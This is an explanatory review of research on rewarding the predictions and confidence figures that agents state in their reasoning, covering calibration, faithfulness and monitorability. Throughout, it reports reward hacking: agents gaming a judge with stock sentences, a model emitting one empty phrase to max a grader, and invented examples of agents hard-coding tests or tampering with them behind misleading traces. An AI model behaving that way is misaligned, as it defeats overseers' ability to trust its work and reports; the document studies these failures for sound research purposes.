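# Grading the predictions in a model's reasoning against what its environment later shows

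## Background: predictions in a model's reasoning and how training can reward them

Language models that work as agents (editing code, browsing websites or moving objects in a simulator) usually write some reasoning before each action, and that reasoning often includes predictions of what the action will do. The environment then shows whether those predictions were right. Several research groups now use this comparison in training, giving the model a higher reward when its predictions match the result. This requires no hand labeling, because the test suite or simulator provides the correct answer.

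Suppose a coding agent has a bug report about a parser. It reads the code, edits one function and writes "this patch should make test_parse pass, 80%". It runs the tests, and test_parse fails.

The text the agent wrote before acting is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The claim about test_parse is a stated prediction, a claim that the environment can later confirm or refute. The environment here is the repository and its test suite, but in other tasks it may be a game, a website or the real world.

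### How training would use the failed test

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The model attempts a task several times, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and an update to the model's weights makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model. In the plain version that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the scorer is a program that returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. The update doesn't use any information about why an attempt scored well, so it makes all the text in a high-scoring attempt slightly more likely, whether or not that text helped.

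An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or on success at the task. After its failed test, the agent might read the error message, find the case it missed and repair the patch so that the whole suite passes. The reward is then 1, and the update makes the entire attempt more likely, including the broken first patch and the misplaced "80%" as well as the repair. If the agent instead runs out of steps, the reward is 0, and the update makes the entire attempt less likely, including any careful reading it did first. In both cases, the reward would have been the same if the agent had written "20%" or made no forecast at all.

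Many of these training runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average and rescales the difference. If the agent tries the parser bug eight times and fixes it twice, the average is 0.25, so the two successes get credit and the six failures get blame, spread equally over every word in the attempt. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

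Luck is a problem too. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, train agents on a task in which an object sits under one of several cups and the agent lifts cups to find it. With two cups left, an agent that stops looking and guesses will be right half the time, and on those occasions an outcome reward reinforces the guess as fully as it would a properly supported answer. (The coding equivalent is an agent that submits its patch without running the tests and happens to be right.)

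A prediction reward adds a second number, calculated by comparing the stated prediction with what the environment showed. One simple choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and lower scores are better. Our agent's 80% before a failure scores 0.8² = 0.64, while a forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09. Even when all eight patches in a group fail, attempts with different forecasts now get different scores, so training can favour those that gave failure a higher probability. Overstating confidence makes the average score worse. If patches of this sort pass half the time, always writing 80% scores 0.34 on average, while writing 50% scores 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when, as here, stating one's true belief gives the best expected score.

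A prediction reward alone does not directly improve the patch. An agent that gives a hopeless edit a 2% chance of working gets nearly the full prediction reward. That is a good reason to keep the outcome reward too, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds the two together.

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the real system closest to the example, a coding agent that writes a short block before every command. The block contains a one-sentence summary of the current state, a forecast, and a label, either "trust" or "abstain". The forecast gives the expected test result (pass, fail or not applicable) and whether the command will exit cleanly, without percentages. Running the command then shows whether the forecast was right. On steps where a test gives a clear result, a forecast labelled "trust" earns reward if it is correct and loses reward if it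 is wrong, while abstaining brings a small fixed penalty. A separate mechanism, closer to ordinary supervised learning than to a reward, trains the agent to write forecasts that match what happened.

A prediction reward is a kind of process supervision, an older idea that scores the steps of a model's reasoning as well as, or instead of, the result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued for process supervision on both performance and safety grounds. A prediction reward fits the description because it scores something the model wrote in the middle of its work, but it only checks the claim against an event and doesn't score the argument for the claim. An agent that predicts test_parse will pass because the function has a short name would get the same score as an agent with a sound argument, provided that both wrote 80%.

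### What the predictions are about, and where the model writes them

The same coding agent could make at least four sorts of prediction.

| What it is about | In the coding example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The next observation | "The next run will show test_parse passing" | The output of the next command |
| The hidden state of the environment | "Some other module still calls the old parser" | Code the agent has not opened yet |
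| The model's own success | "I will have fixed this bug by the end" | The final grading |
| Events in the world | "The maintainers will release this fix within a month" | Waiting |

These categories can overlap. For example, if test_parse is the only test that counts, a forecast about the next run is also a forecast of the agent's own success.

Predictions about hidden state need not concern the future at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, who train agents that see their surroundings through images, separate the question "what is the current state?" from "what is next?" and have the model answer both. In the cups task, the agent writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4" before it acts. The simulator knows where the object is, and it can also work out exactly which cups the evidence so far has left open. These are different standards. A line that names only cup 4 may turn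 out true and still go beyond the evidence. (In the main version of their method, Sin and colleagues use the second standard to score the agent's action, and the reward never reads the line.)

Where the prediction appears also matters, mostly because a scorer has to find it. The "80%" in our example is in the middle of a sentence of free reasoning, so a program would have to extract it and work out which test it refers to. Most designs avoid this by asking the model to put its prediction in a marked field within the turn. The model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reasons freely and then writes the state it expects next between two markers, so that it can be compared with the real one. The third option is to ask the model a separate question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ask a second agent,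 running on the same underlying model, how likely a coding task is to succeed. They ask before the work starts, at several points during it, and once the patch is finished.

Adding a prediction field can change an agent's behaviour even if no one scores the predictions in it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded agents for following a given format, agents with free reasoning scored 0.67 overall across five kinds of task, and agents with marked fields for the current and next states scored 0.76. (Agents with no reasoning scored 0.28.) So when a method introduces a prediction field and a prediction reward together, part of any gain may come from the field.

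Only some of the possible combinations are common. Predictions of the next observation and of hidden state mostly go in a marked field before the action. Predictions of the model's own success go in a field after the answer, as in the work of Damani and colleagues, or in reply to a separate question. For events in the world, the forecast is usually the whole task, so the probability is the answer. Similarly, the model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) acts as the environment, and its task is to predict what an agent would observe. Predictions of every kind also appear in free reasoning, where they are hardest to score.

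### Calibration, faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

People want several things from a stated prediction besides its being right, and the words for them are easy to run together.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if, for every level p, the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. Calibration is a property of many predictions, so one failed test after an "80%" prediction doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. Coding agents have been poorly calibrated. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches for 100 tasks and estimated a 73% chance of success on average, while the actual success rate was 35%.

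Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning trace reflects what determines the model's behaviour. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set a strict standard for it, requiring that the model's internal activations encode what a reasoning step states and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. Nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to check this directly, as Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, so researchers use proxy tests. One test is whether seeing the trace and answer for one question helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. A second is whether the answer changes when the trace is cut short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do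 Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran the second test before and after training a small model with an outcome reward on 40 tasks. In 19 of them, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training.

Legibility, the least demanding of the four, is how easily a person or another model can follow the trace. Emmons and colleagues grade it from 0 to 4, and a confused or wrong trace can still get full marks if a reader can follow it.

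Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect or predict the model's behaviour from its trace. It depends on who the overseer is and what they are looking for. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable by a class of monitors if a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on held-out test cases.

A prediction can have any one of these properties and lack the rest. Here are four versions of the coding agent, all invented:

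- Before every patch the agent writes the code "k8", which the scorer reads as 80%, and four patches in five do pass. That is perfect calibration. But the agent writes the same code for good and bad patches, so it reflects nothing the model has worked out about any of them, and it means nothing to a reader or a monitor.
- The agent has hard-coded the output that test_parse looks for, and it writes this down, in a private shorthand, as its reason for expecting a pass at 80%. The trace is faithful. No person or monitor can decode it, though, and the hard-coding is clumsy enough that such patches pass only half the time.
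- The agent does the same hard-coding with the same results, but writes in clear English that the patch now handles empty strings, so test_parse should pass, 80%. This is legible and nothing else. A monitor looking for cheating would find an ordinary bug fix.
- Whenever the agent is about to tamper with the test file, its trace turns to gibberish and its forecast drops to 10%, although the doctored test nearly always passes and the agent proceeds as if that were certain. Neither the words nor the number is an honest account of anything, but a monitor that has learned the pattern will catch the tampering.

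Li and colleagues found two real cases in which the properties partly separate. In the first, models looked for security holes in code. Altering an internal direction linked to one of the stated reasoning steps changed a model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is limited evidence that the step influenced the verdict. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer, graded the analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. In the second case, a monitor reliably detected when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rule that used only the final answer did as well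 as the monitor.

### Two hopes and a worry

The first hope for prediction rewards is denser feedback. An agent may run dozens of commands before its single final grade, and Ge and colleagues want each checked forecast to provide feedback on its own step. The second hope is more honest reasoning. OpenAI expected process supervision to yield reasoning that people endorse, and a prediction reward might improve on that, since a forecast checked against test results can't score well just by sounding good. The main worry is that a model may learn to write its reasoning for the score. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that traces are informative partly because ordinary outcome training doesn't score them. It only pushes them to help reach a correct answer, so they can contain things that a model would learn to keep out of its graded output, such as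 an intention to cheat. Scoring the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful record. Our agent might learn to tune the number in its forecast to the scorer and leave out what actually determines its patch. Rewarding only a marked field may not fully prevent this, because the same weights write the field and the free text beside it, and Korbak and colleagues warn of such spillover from graded outputs to ungraded reasoning.

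## Finding a prediction in the reasoning and checking it

A prediction reward needs a grader, a program that reads what the model wrote and returns a number. Researchers graded reasoning steps before they had environments to check them against, and at first they used human graders.

### Process supervision with human labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. The first version reached one right answer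 with a solution that included the claim "there are 2 days in a day". Final-answer error was similar for the two versions, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but trace error was 19.8% for the first and 11.4% for the second.

The same team trained reward models, which are language models that score another model's work. A process reward model was trained on human labels for individual steps, and an outcome reward model was trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Using its scores as the reward, instead of whether the final answer was correct, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

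In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder competition problems and collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. They used reward models built on GPT-4 to pick the best of many attempts at each problem, without reinforcement learning. The process reward model picked a correct answer on 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

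The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers and only the type of feedback varied. Step feedback gave better results at every data size. They argue that most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so labelling the whole attempt "wrong" adds little information, while a step label shows where the mistake is. Uesato and colleagues had found a near tie in final answers, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the small number of step labels in that study.

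Human labels are expensive, and people disagree about them. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotated solutions because the raters disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. One of their best models had an average trace error of 3.8%, but this fell to 0.5% if both raters had to see an error and rose to 7.1% if one was enough.

### How reliable are learned step graders?

A training run produces too many steps for people to label, so in practice a learned process reward model grades them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this with a programmatic check. The learned grader predicts whether a step is right, and a model in training can exploit the grader's errors. A programmatic check runs code to get the result, as when running the test suite shows whether a forecast about test_parse was correct.

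*ProcessBench* (2024) measured how well graders find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The process reward models of the time typically did worse than general language models prompted for a critique. The benchmark's score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores of between 27 and 32 out of 100 for three graders trained on automatically generated labels, and 74 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a better-resourced grader. GPT-4o scored 62 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 88. These models are all from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones probably do better. Automatically generated labels are still a problem, though, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) again reports a very low score for a grader trained on them.

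A grader can do well on a fixed set of solutions and still fail when a model trains against it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With one grader, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. When they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the scores dropped, and they estimated that 43% of the gain in reward came from style. With the Qwen grader, which looks for wrong steps, the model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The reward hit its maximum within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

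The low accuracy is not so surprising, given a 1.5-billion-parameter model, very hard problems and no outcome reward, but the rise in reward is worrying. Checking against the environment would not have caught that last answer either, because it contains no claim that an environment could show to be false.

### From a sentence to a reward

Suppose again that a coding agent writes "this patch should make test_parse pass, 80%". To reward or penalise that forecast, a training system has to get the agent to state it, find it in the text, identify the observation that settles it, score the forecast against that observation, and decide which words the score should affect.

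Getting a forecast can be as simple as asking for one in the prompt and paying a small bonus for the right format. Ge and colleagues take more trouble. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune their coding agent on 12,500 successful runs with a forecast block added to every step. The forecasts in these examples are copies of the logged results, so at this stage the agent imitates forecasts that are always right, including some that no one could have made in advance. Reinforcement learning then has to correct for that. (Asking for predictions doesn't commit anyone to scoring them. The game-playing agent of Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, predicts in plain language what each available move would do, but its training reward depends only on whether it wins.)

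A short program can find the prediction when the agent has to choose from a fixed vocabulary, such as "pass" or "fail" in the blocks that Ge and colleagues use. Free text usually needs another language model to interpret it, and the agent may not have written a prediction at all. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that carries out simulated science experiments and a judge model that compares the agent's predictions with the results. The judge's instructions cover cases where the agent lists its inventory instead of an expected result. The judge proposes better prompts, and no training reward is involved.

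The forecast then has to be checked against a relevant observation. If the agent's next command only lists some files, the output has no bearing on test_parse. Ge and colleagues use a fixed program that classifies each command before it runs by whether it performs a check, then reads the result. *RLAnything* (2026) takes a looser approach, in which a judge model is given the agent's whole reasoning, its action and the next observation, and fails the step if, among other things, the observation contradicts the action.

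For the number, Ge and colleagues use their trust-or-abstain scheme. With α as the reward for a correct trusted forecast, γ as the penalty for a wrong one and κ as the charge for abstaining, they set

γ = αq* / (1 − q*)

where q* is a target accuracy. If the target is 75%, a wrong forecast costs three times what a right one earns, and trusting breaks even when the forecast has exactly a 75% chance of being right. Abstaining also costs something, so the agent does best to start trusting slightly earlier. With α = 1 and κ = 0.2, for example, trusting beats abstaining above 70%.

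The last decision is which tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the score should affect. In Ge and colleagues' system, the reward for trusting or abstaining acts on the reasoning, the trust label and the command. The supervised loss that trains the forecast acts directly on only two tokens. Neither is applied to the one-sentence summary, because nothing checks it. But the model computes its forecast from the preceding reasoning, so even a loss on two tokens changes how the model processes that reasoning.

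### VAGEN: a judge model compares the agent's words with the simulator

Hidden state and next state are harder to put into a fixed vocabulary, particularly when the agent sees its surroundings as images. In VAGEN, Wang and colleagues have the agent describe the current state in one marked field, reason in another, predict the next state in a third and then act. The simulator knows the true state and exports it as text, such as "box0 is above and on the right side of the player". A small judge model, GPT-4.1 nano, compares each of the agent's two descriptions with the matching true state and answers yes or no. The total reward for a turn is

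task reward + format reward + 0.5 × (current state matches) + 0.5 × (next state matches)

where each match counts as 1 or 0, or as a fraction if a rule does the scoring. In the navigation task, success is worth 10 and correct formatting 0.5. So an agent that described everything correctly for ten turns would earn as much for its descriptions as for completing the task.

The check compares the prediction with the true state, so a lucky guess gets full marks. Sin and colleagues instead judge a prediction by what the evidence supports.

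VAGEN also changes how credit reaches individual words. It doesn't use GRPO. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The usual method works backwards from the end of the attempt one token at a time, which gives a weak signal about any particular turn. Wang and colleagues first calculate credit for whole turns:

δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}

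Here r_t is the reward for turn t, V_t is the critic's estimate at the end of that turn's text, and A_t is the credit the turn receives. γ, which is unrelated to the penalty above, discounts later rewards, and λ controls how much credit flows back from later turns. If γ is 1, the critic's estimate rises from 6 to 6.5, and the agent earns 0.5 for format and a total of 1 for two correct descriptions, then δ is 2. If the judge rejects the prediction, δ is 1.5.

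A second calculation attaches A_t to the last token of the turn and passes it backwards through the rest of the turn. This keeps the credit close to the turn that produced it, but it doesn't separate the prediction from the action, so a correct prediction about a bad move still makes that move somewhat more likely.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into holes. The other three tasks are finding objects in a simulated home, controlling a robot arm, and writing code that reproduces a picture. The scores are success rates, except for the picture task, which is scored by image similarity.

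| Task | Untrained | Plain RL, free reasoning | Plain RL, marked fields | Full VAGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| FrozenLake | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Navigation | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Robot arm | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Picture code | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Full VAGEN scores 0.15 higher overall than plain reinforcement learning with free reasoning, but 0.09 of that comes from the marked fields alone. The judge's reward and the new credit assignment together add the other 0.06, mostly in Sokoban. The picture task uses only the credit assignment because it has no changing world to predict. The gain from the two additions also depends on the base model. On Sokoban, they raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.63 to 0.92, but raised that of a 2-billion-parameter model from another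 family only from 0.36 to 0.39.

Wang and colleagues also tried each addition separately and compared success rates during training. The judge's reward gave a consistent improvement, while the credit assignment gave large gains on some tasks but unstable training on others. So rewarding the predictions seems to help, though by less than the headline comparison suggests.

### How agents gamed the judge

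Late in training on FrozenLake, agents settled on a few stock sentences that they used on very different boards. One was "The player will be at the position of the gift", where the gift is the goal. The judge's instructions help explain why this worked. Any prediction passes if the player ends the turn on the goal, and a failed prediction scores zero, with no penalty. An agent can therefore write the sentence every turn and earn the reward whenever it reaches the goal. The Sokoban judge similarly passes any prediction if the box ends up on its target.

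Another late answer described a hole to the player's right, but the simulator's list contained no holes. Its statement about the goal was correct, and the FrozenLake instructions prioritize the goal's direction over everything else.

Wang and colleagues found this behaviour more pronounced with their improved credit assignment. That is to be expected, since a method that delivers rewards more precisely also delivers a flawed reward more precisely. But stock phrasing alone doesn't prove gaming. Agents trained without the judge's reward also drifted towards short, repetitive sentences, and a navigation turn may need no more than "I will move forward-left to reach the pot".

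Their main countermeasure is to have a program grade the agent's text instead of the judge. A language model only converts the text into a structured list of objects and relations, which the program compares with the true list. The program computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's claims that are true with the share of the true facts that the agent mentioned. If there are three true relations and the agent correctly states only one, its F1 is 0.5. If it correctly states two, its F1 is 0.8. Under the original Sokoban instructions, a single relation could be enough for the judge to answer yes.

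Wang and colleagues also penalize repetition. The system tracks the agent's most frequent sentences, and in Sokoban it deducts 0.1 when a response is one of these and has an F1 below 0.7. Accurate stock sentences escape the penalty, as intended. The deduction is small next to the 0.5 available for a match, so most of the pressure against inaccurate stock sentences probably has to come from the F1 score. For cruder cases, they suggest a simple filter that rejects text with no relevant content before scoring.

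### Rules, embeddings and judge models

These systems use three basic ways of comparing a prediction with an outcome, and the F1 method combines two of them.

| Checker | What it can read | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Values from a fixed list, such as pass or fail | Almost nothing per check, but someone has to design the list and train the model to use it | Ignores everything outside the list |
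| Embedding distance | Any text, and with some models images | One pass through a fairly small model | Misses small differences that decide whether a claim is true |
| Judge model | Free text, including paraphrases and approximate numbers | A language-model call for every field on every turn | Makes mistakes, and its instructions may have loopholes |
| Judge extracts, rule compares | Free text about a known set of objects | A language-model call, plus a structured record of the true state | Inherits extraction errors and ignores unlisted objects |

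An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, with similar content getting similar numbers. Wang and colleagues first used CLIP, a model that embeds images and text together, to compare the agent's words with the picture. They stopped because the scores hardly changed with fine spatial detail. This is a serious problem in Sokoban, where "the box is left of the target" and "the box is right of the target" differ by one word but require opposite moves.

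Judge models can handle such details and, unlike exact rules, can recognize the same fact in different words. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives a judge the predicted and true next observations and has it grade whether the agent got the effect of its action right, regardless of wording. But judges add a lot of computation at training scale. A VAGEN run on Sokoban used about 23 million judge tokens on top of 40 hours of GPU time.

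Ge and colleagues argue that embeddings and judges only approximate correctness and that judges can also be gamed, so they limit their forecasts to things a program can check. As a result, their grader can't reward an agent for realising that another module still calls the old parser unless a test happens to reveal it. An exact rule is safer when it can express the claim that matters. For descriptions of a scene, having a judge extract the claims and a rule check them looks like the best compromise so far, but the evidence comes from a handful of simple games.

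Few papers directly compare grading methods in training. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* compares judge models with embeddings as rewards for next-state predictions. *SeekJudge* (2026) addresses the simpler question of whether an agent completed its task. It appears to be the first work on computer-use agents to train with a judge's reward in place of the environment's own rule and compare the two.

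### Missing and corrupted outcomes

Many predictions are never confirmed or refuted. The agent may predict that test_parse will pass and then reach its step limit before running it, or the test may crash for an unrelated reason.

Giving such forecasts a score of zero can bias training that compares attempts with each other. If the other forecasts in a group average −0.5, a zero is well above average and training will favour whatever led to it. Ge and colleagues therefore calculate their averages only over steps where a check gave a clear result, and all other steps get the ordinary credit for the whole attempt. Their design still gives an unsure agent a reason not to run a test, because abstaining is penalised only when a test gives a clear result. The outcome reward counteracts this incentive, since an agent that never tests its patches will presumably fix fewer bugs.

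Counting unresolved predictions as correct would be worse. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studies agents that write game-playing programs, list the assumptions those programs rely on, and write a check for each assumption. The agents are told that an assumption nothing could contradict is uninformative, and that a check that returns no verdict in doubtful cases is better than one that always passes. Checks that can fail also raise false alarms, which in the game Seaquest happened in 21% of episodes in which nothing had changed.

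A corrupted outcome is harder to notice, because the grader still receives a clear answer. Flaky tests, for example, sometimes fail even though the code is fine. If test_parse fails at random one time in ten, the best forecast that a perfect patch will pass is 90%. Training will teach the agent to write 90%, which is accurate for the test but too low for the quality of the patch. Under a trust-or-abstain scheme with a high enough target, trusting would never score better than abstaining on this test, however good the patch. Running the test several times helps but takes more computing.

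The agent can also corrupt the outcome. If it edits test_parse to always pass, it can forecast a pass at 99% and earn nearly the whole prediction reward along with the outcome reward. Uesato and colleagues argued that process supervision removes this kind of incentive. When a person rates each action on its own merits, tampering with later results doesn't raise that action's rating. A prediction reward lacks this protection because it depends on what happens after the action. It may even make tampering slightly more attractive, since a rigged test is very easy to predict.

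To guard against tampering, forecasts can be settled with a clean copy of the tests that the agent can't reach. That works for tests that existed before the agent started. But Ge and colleagues also count reproduction scripts as checks. These are short programs that trigger the reported bug, and coding agents often write them themselves, so there may be no clean copy. The alternative is to penalise tampering, which Uesato and colleagues point out only works when someone can detect it.

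## Rewarding stated probabilities

When a model answers a question with a known answer, the training program already checks whether the answer is right. The same check can also score a forecast such as "I am 60% sure", so rewarding forecasts takes almost no extra work. The hard part is choosing a formula that makes the model state its real chance of being right without giving it a reason to answer badly.

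### Why rewarding correct answers favours confident guessing

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 from guessing and 0 from writing "I don't know", so it should guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that guessing is the best choice whatever the model believes, as long as "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer. The effect appears on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes many fewer errors because it often declines to answer. The team's earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), compares models that guess to students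 guessing on a hard exam.

As with the coding agent's "80%", this reward ignores stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with this reward and then asked how confident it was in each answer. It gave nearly all of them a confidence between 90% and 100%, whether or not they were right. The model was already overconfident before training, and training did not correct this.

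### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues call their alternative RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1 in a marked field. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

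p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns p² on average. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36. Stating 0.5 earns 0.35 and claiming certainty earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, so a small error in confidence loses much less reward than a large one.

The formula also has to keep the model from choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and giving it a confidence of 0, which would be perfectly calibrated. It does so because the expected reward, p², rises with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance and at most 0 for one that is sure to be wrong.

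The reward should use squared rather than absolute distance when the target is a single right-or-wrong result, because absolute distance is not a proper scoring rule. If a model has a 0.6 probability of being correct, stating 0.6 gives an average absolute distance of 0.48, while claiming certainty gives only 0.40. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) mainly uses absolute distance to reward a small model for keeping its confidence close to its probability of being correct. That works if the target is a good estimate of the probability, for example from many attempts at the same question.

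Being proper isn't enough either. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) restates RLCR with a general scoring rule in place of the Brier score, but the guarantee covers only some of these rules. Damani and colleagues give the exact condition. Let S(q, z) be the penalty for stating q when the result is z, and let λ be the reward for a right answer. The model has no reason to prefer a worse answer as long as

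S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the left side grows without limit as p approaches 0, and no finite reward for correctness is enough.

### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two kinds of question. The first was 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so the model often had too little information. The second was 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

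To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The unfamiliar tasks in this table are question sets unlike the training data. For example, both models were tested on trivia, and the one trained on HotpotQA was also tested on mathematics.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
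|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar tasks, RLCR greatly reduced the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar tasks, it roughly halved the error, to 0.21 and 0.25, which are still large. Results on single datasets can also mislead. For example, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because its stated confidence was about 90% everywhere and every method got about 90% of that dataset right.

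A model could get a low calibration error by always stating its average accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR also gave confidences that somewhat separated right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a random right answer had a higher confidence than a random wrong one was 0.69, compared with 0.50 (chance level) for the model trained only for correctness.

The obvious alternative to RLCR is a second model that reads the finished answer and estimates its chance of being right. On HotpotQA this had a calibration error of 0.07, a little worse than RLCR. On mathematics it matched RLCR's 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's main advantage there is needing one model instead of two. RLCR's gains also vary with the starting model. On HotpotQA, it cut the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36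 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B.

RLCR scores only the number in the final field, not the reasoning or the written analysis of uncertainty. The training update still acts on the whole output, so it can change both. In the mathematics runs, the analyses stayed generic and often didn't mention specific solution steps, even as the numbers improved. On HotpotQA, telling the trained model to skip the analysis raised its calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its output by more than half. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the benefit came from the reward, and writing the analysis added a little.

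To get better analyses in mathematics, the team first had the model imitate 500 examples written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This reduced the calibration error to 0.08, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt to forbid this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

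### When failing on purpose pays

Damani and colleagues also tried the Brier score alone, with no reward for correctness. Accuracy fell to zero, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they applied the update only to the analysis and the confidence, not to the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

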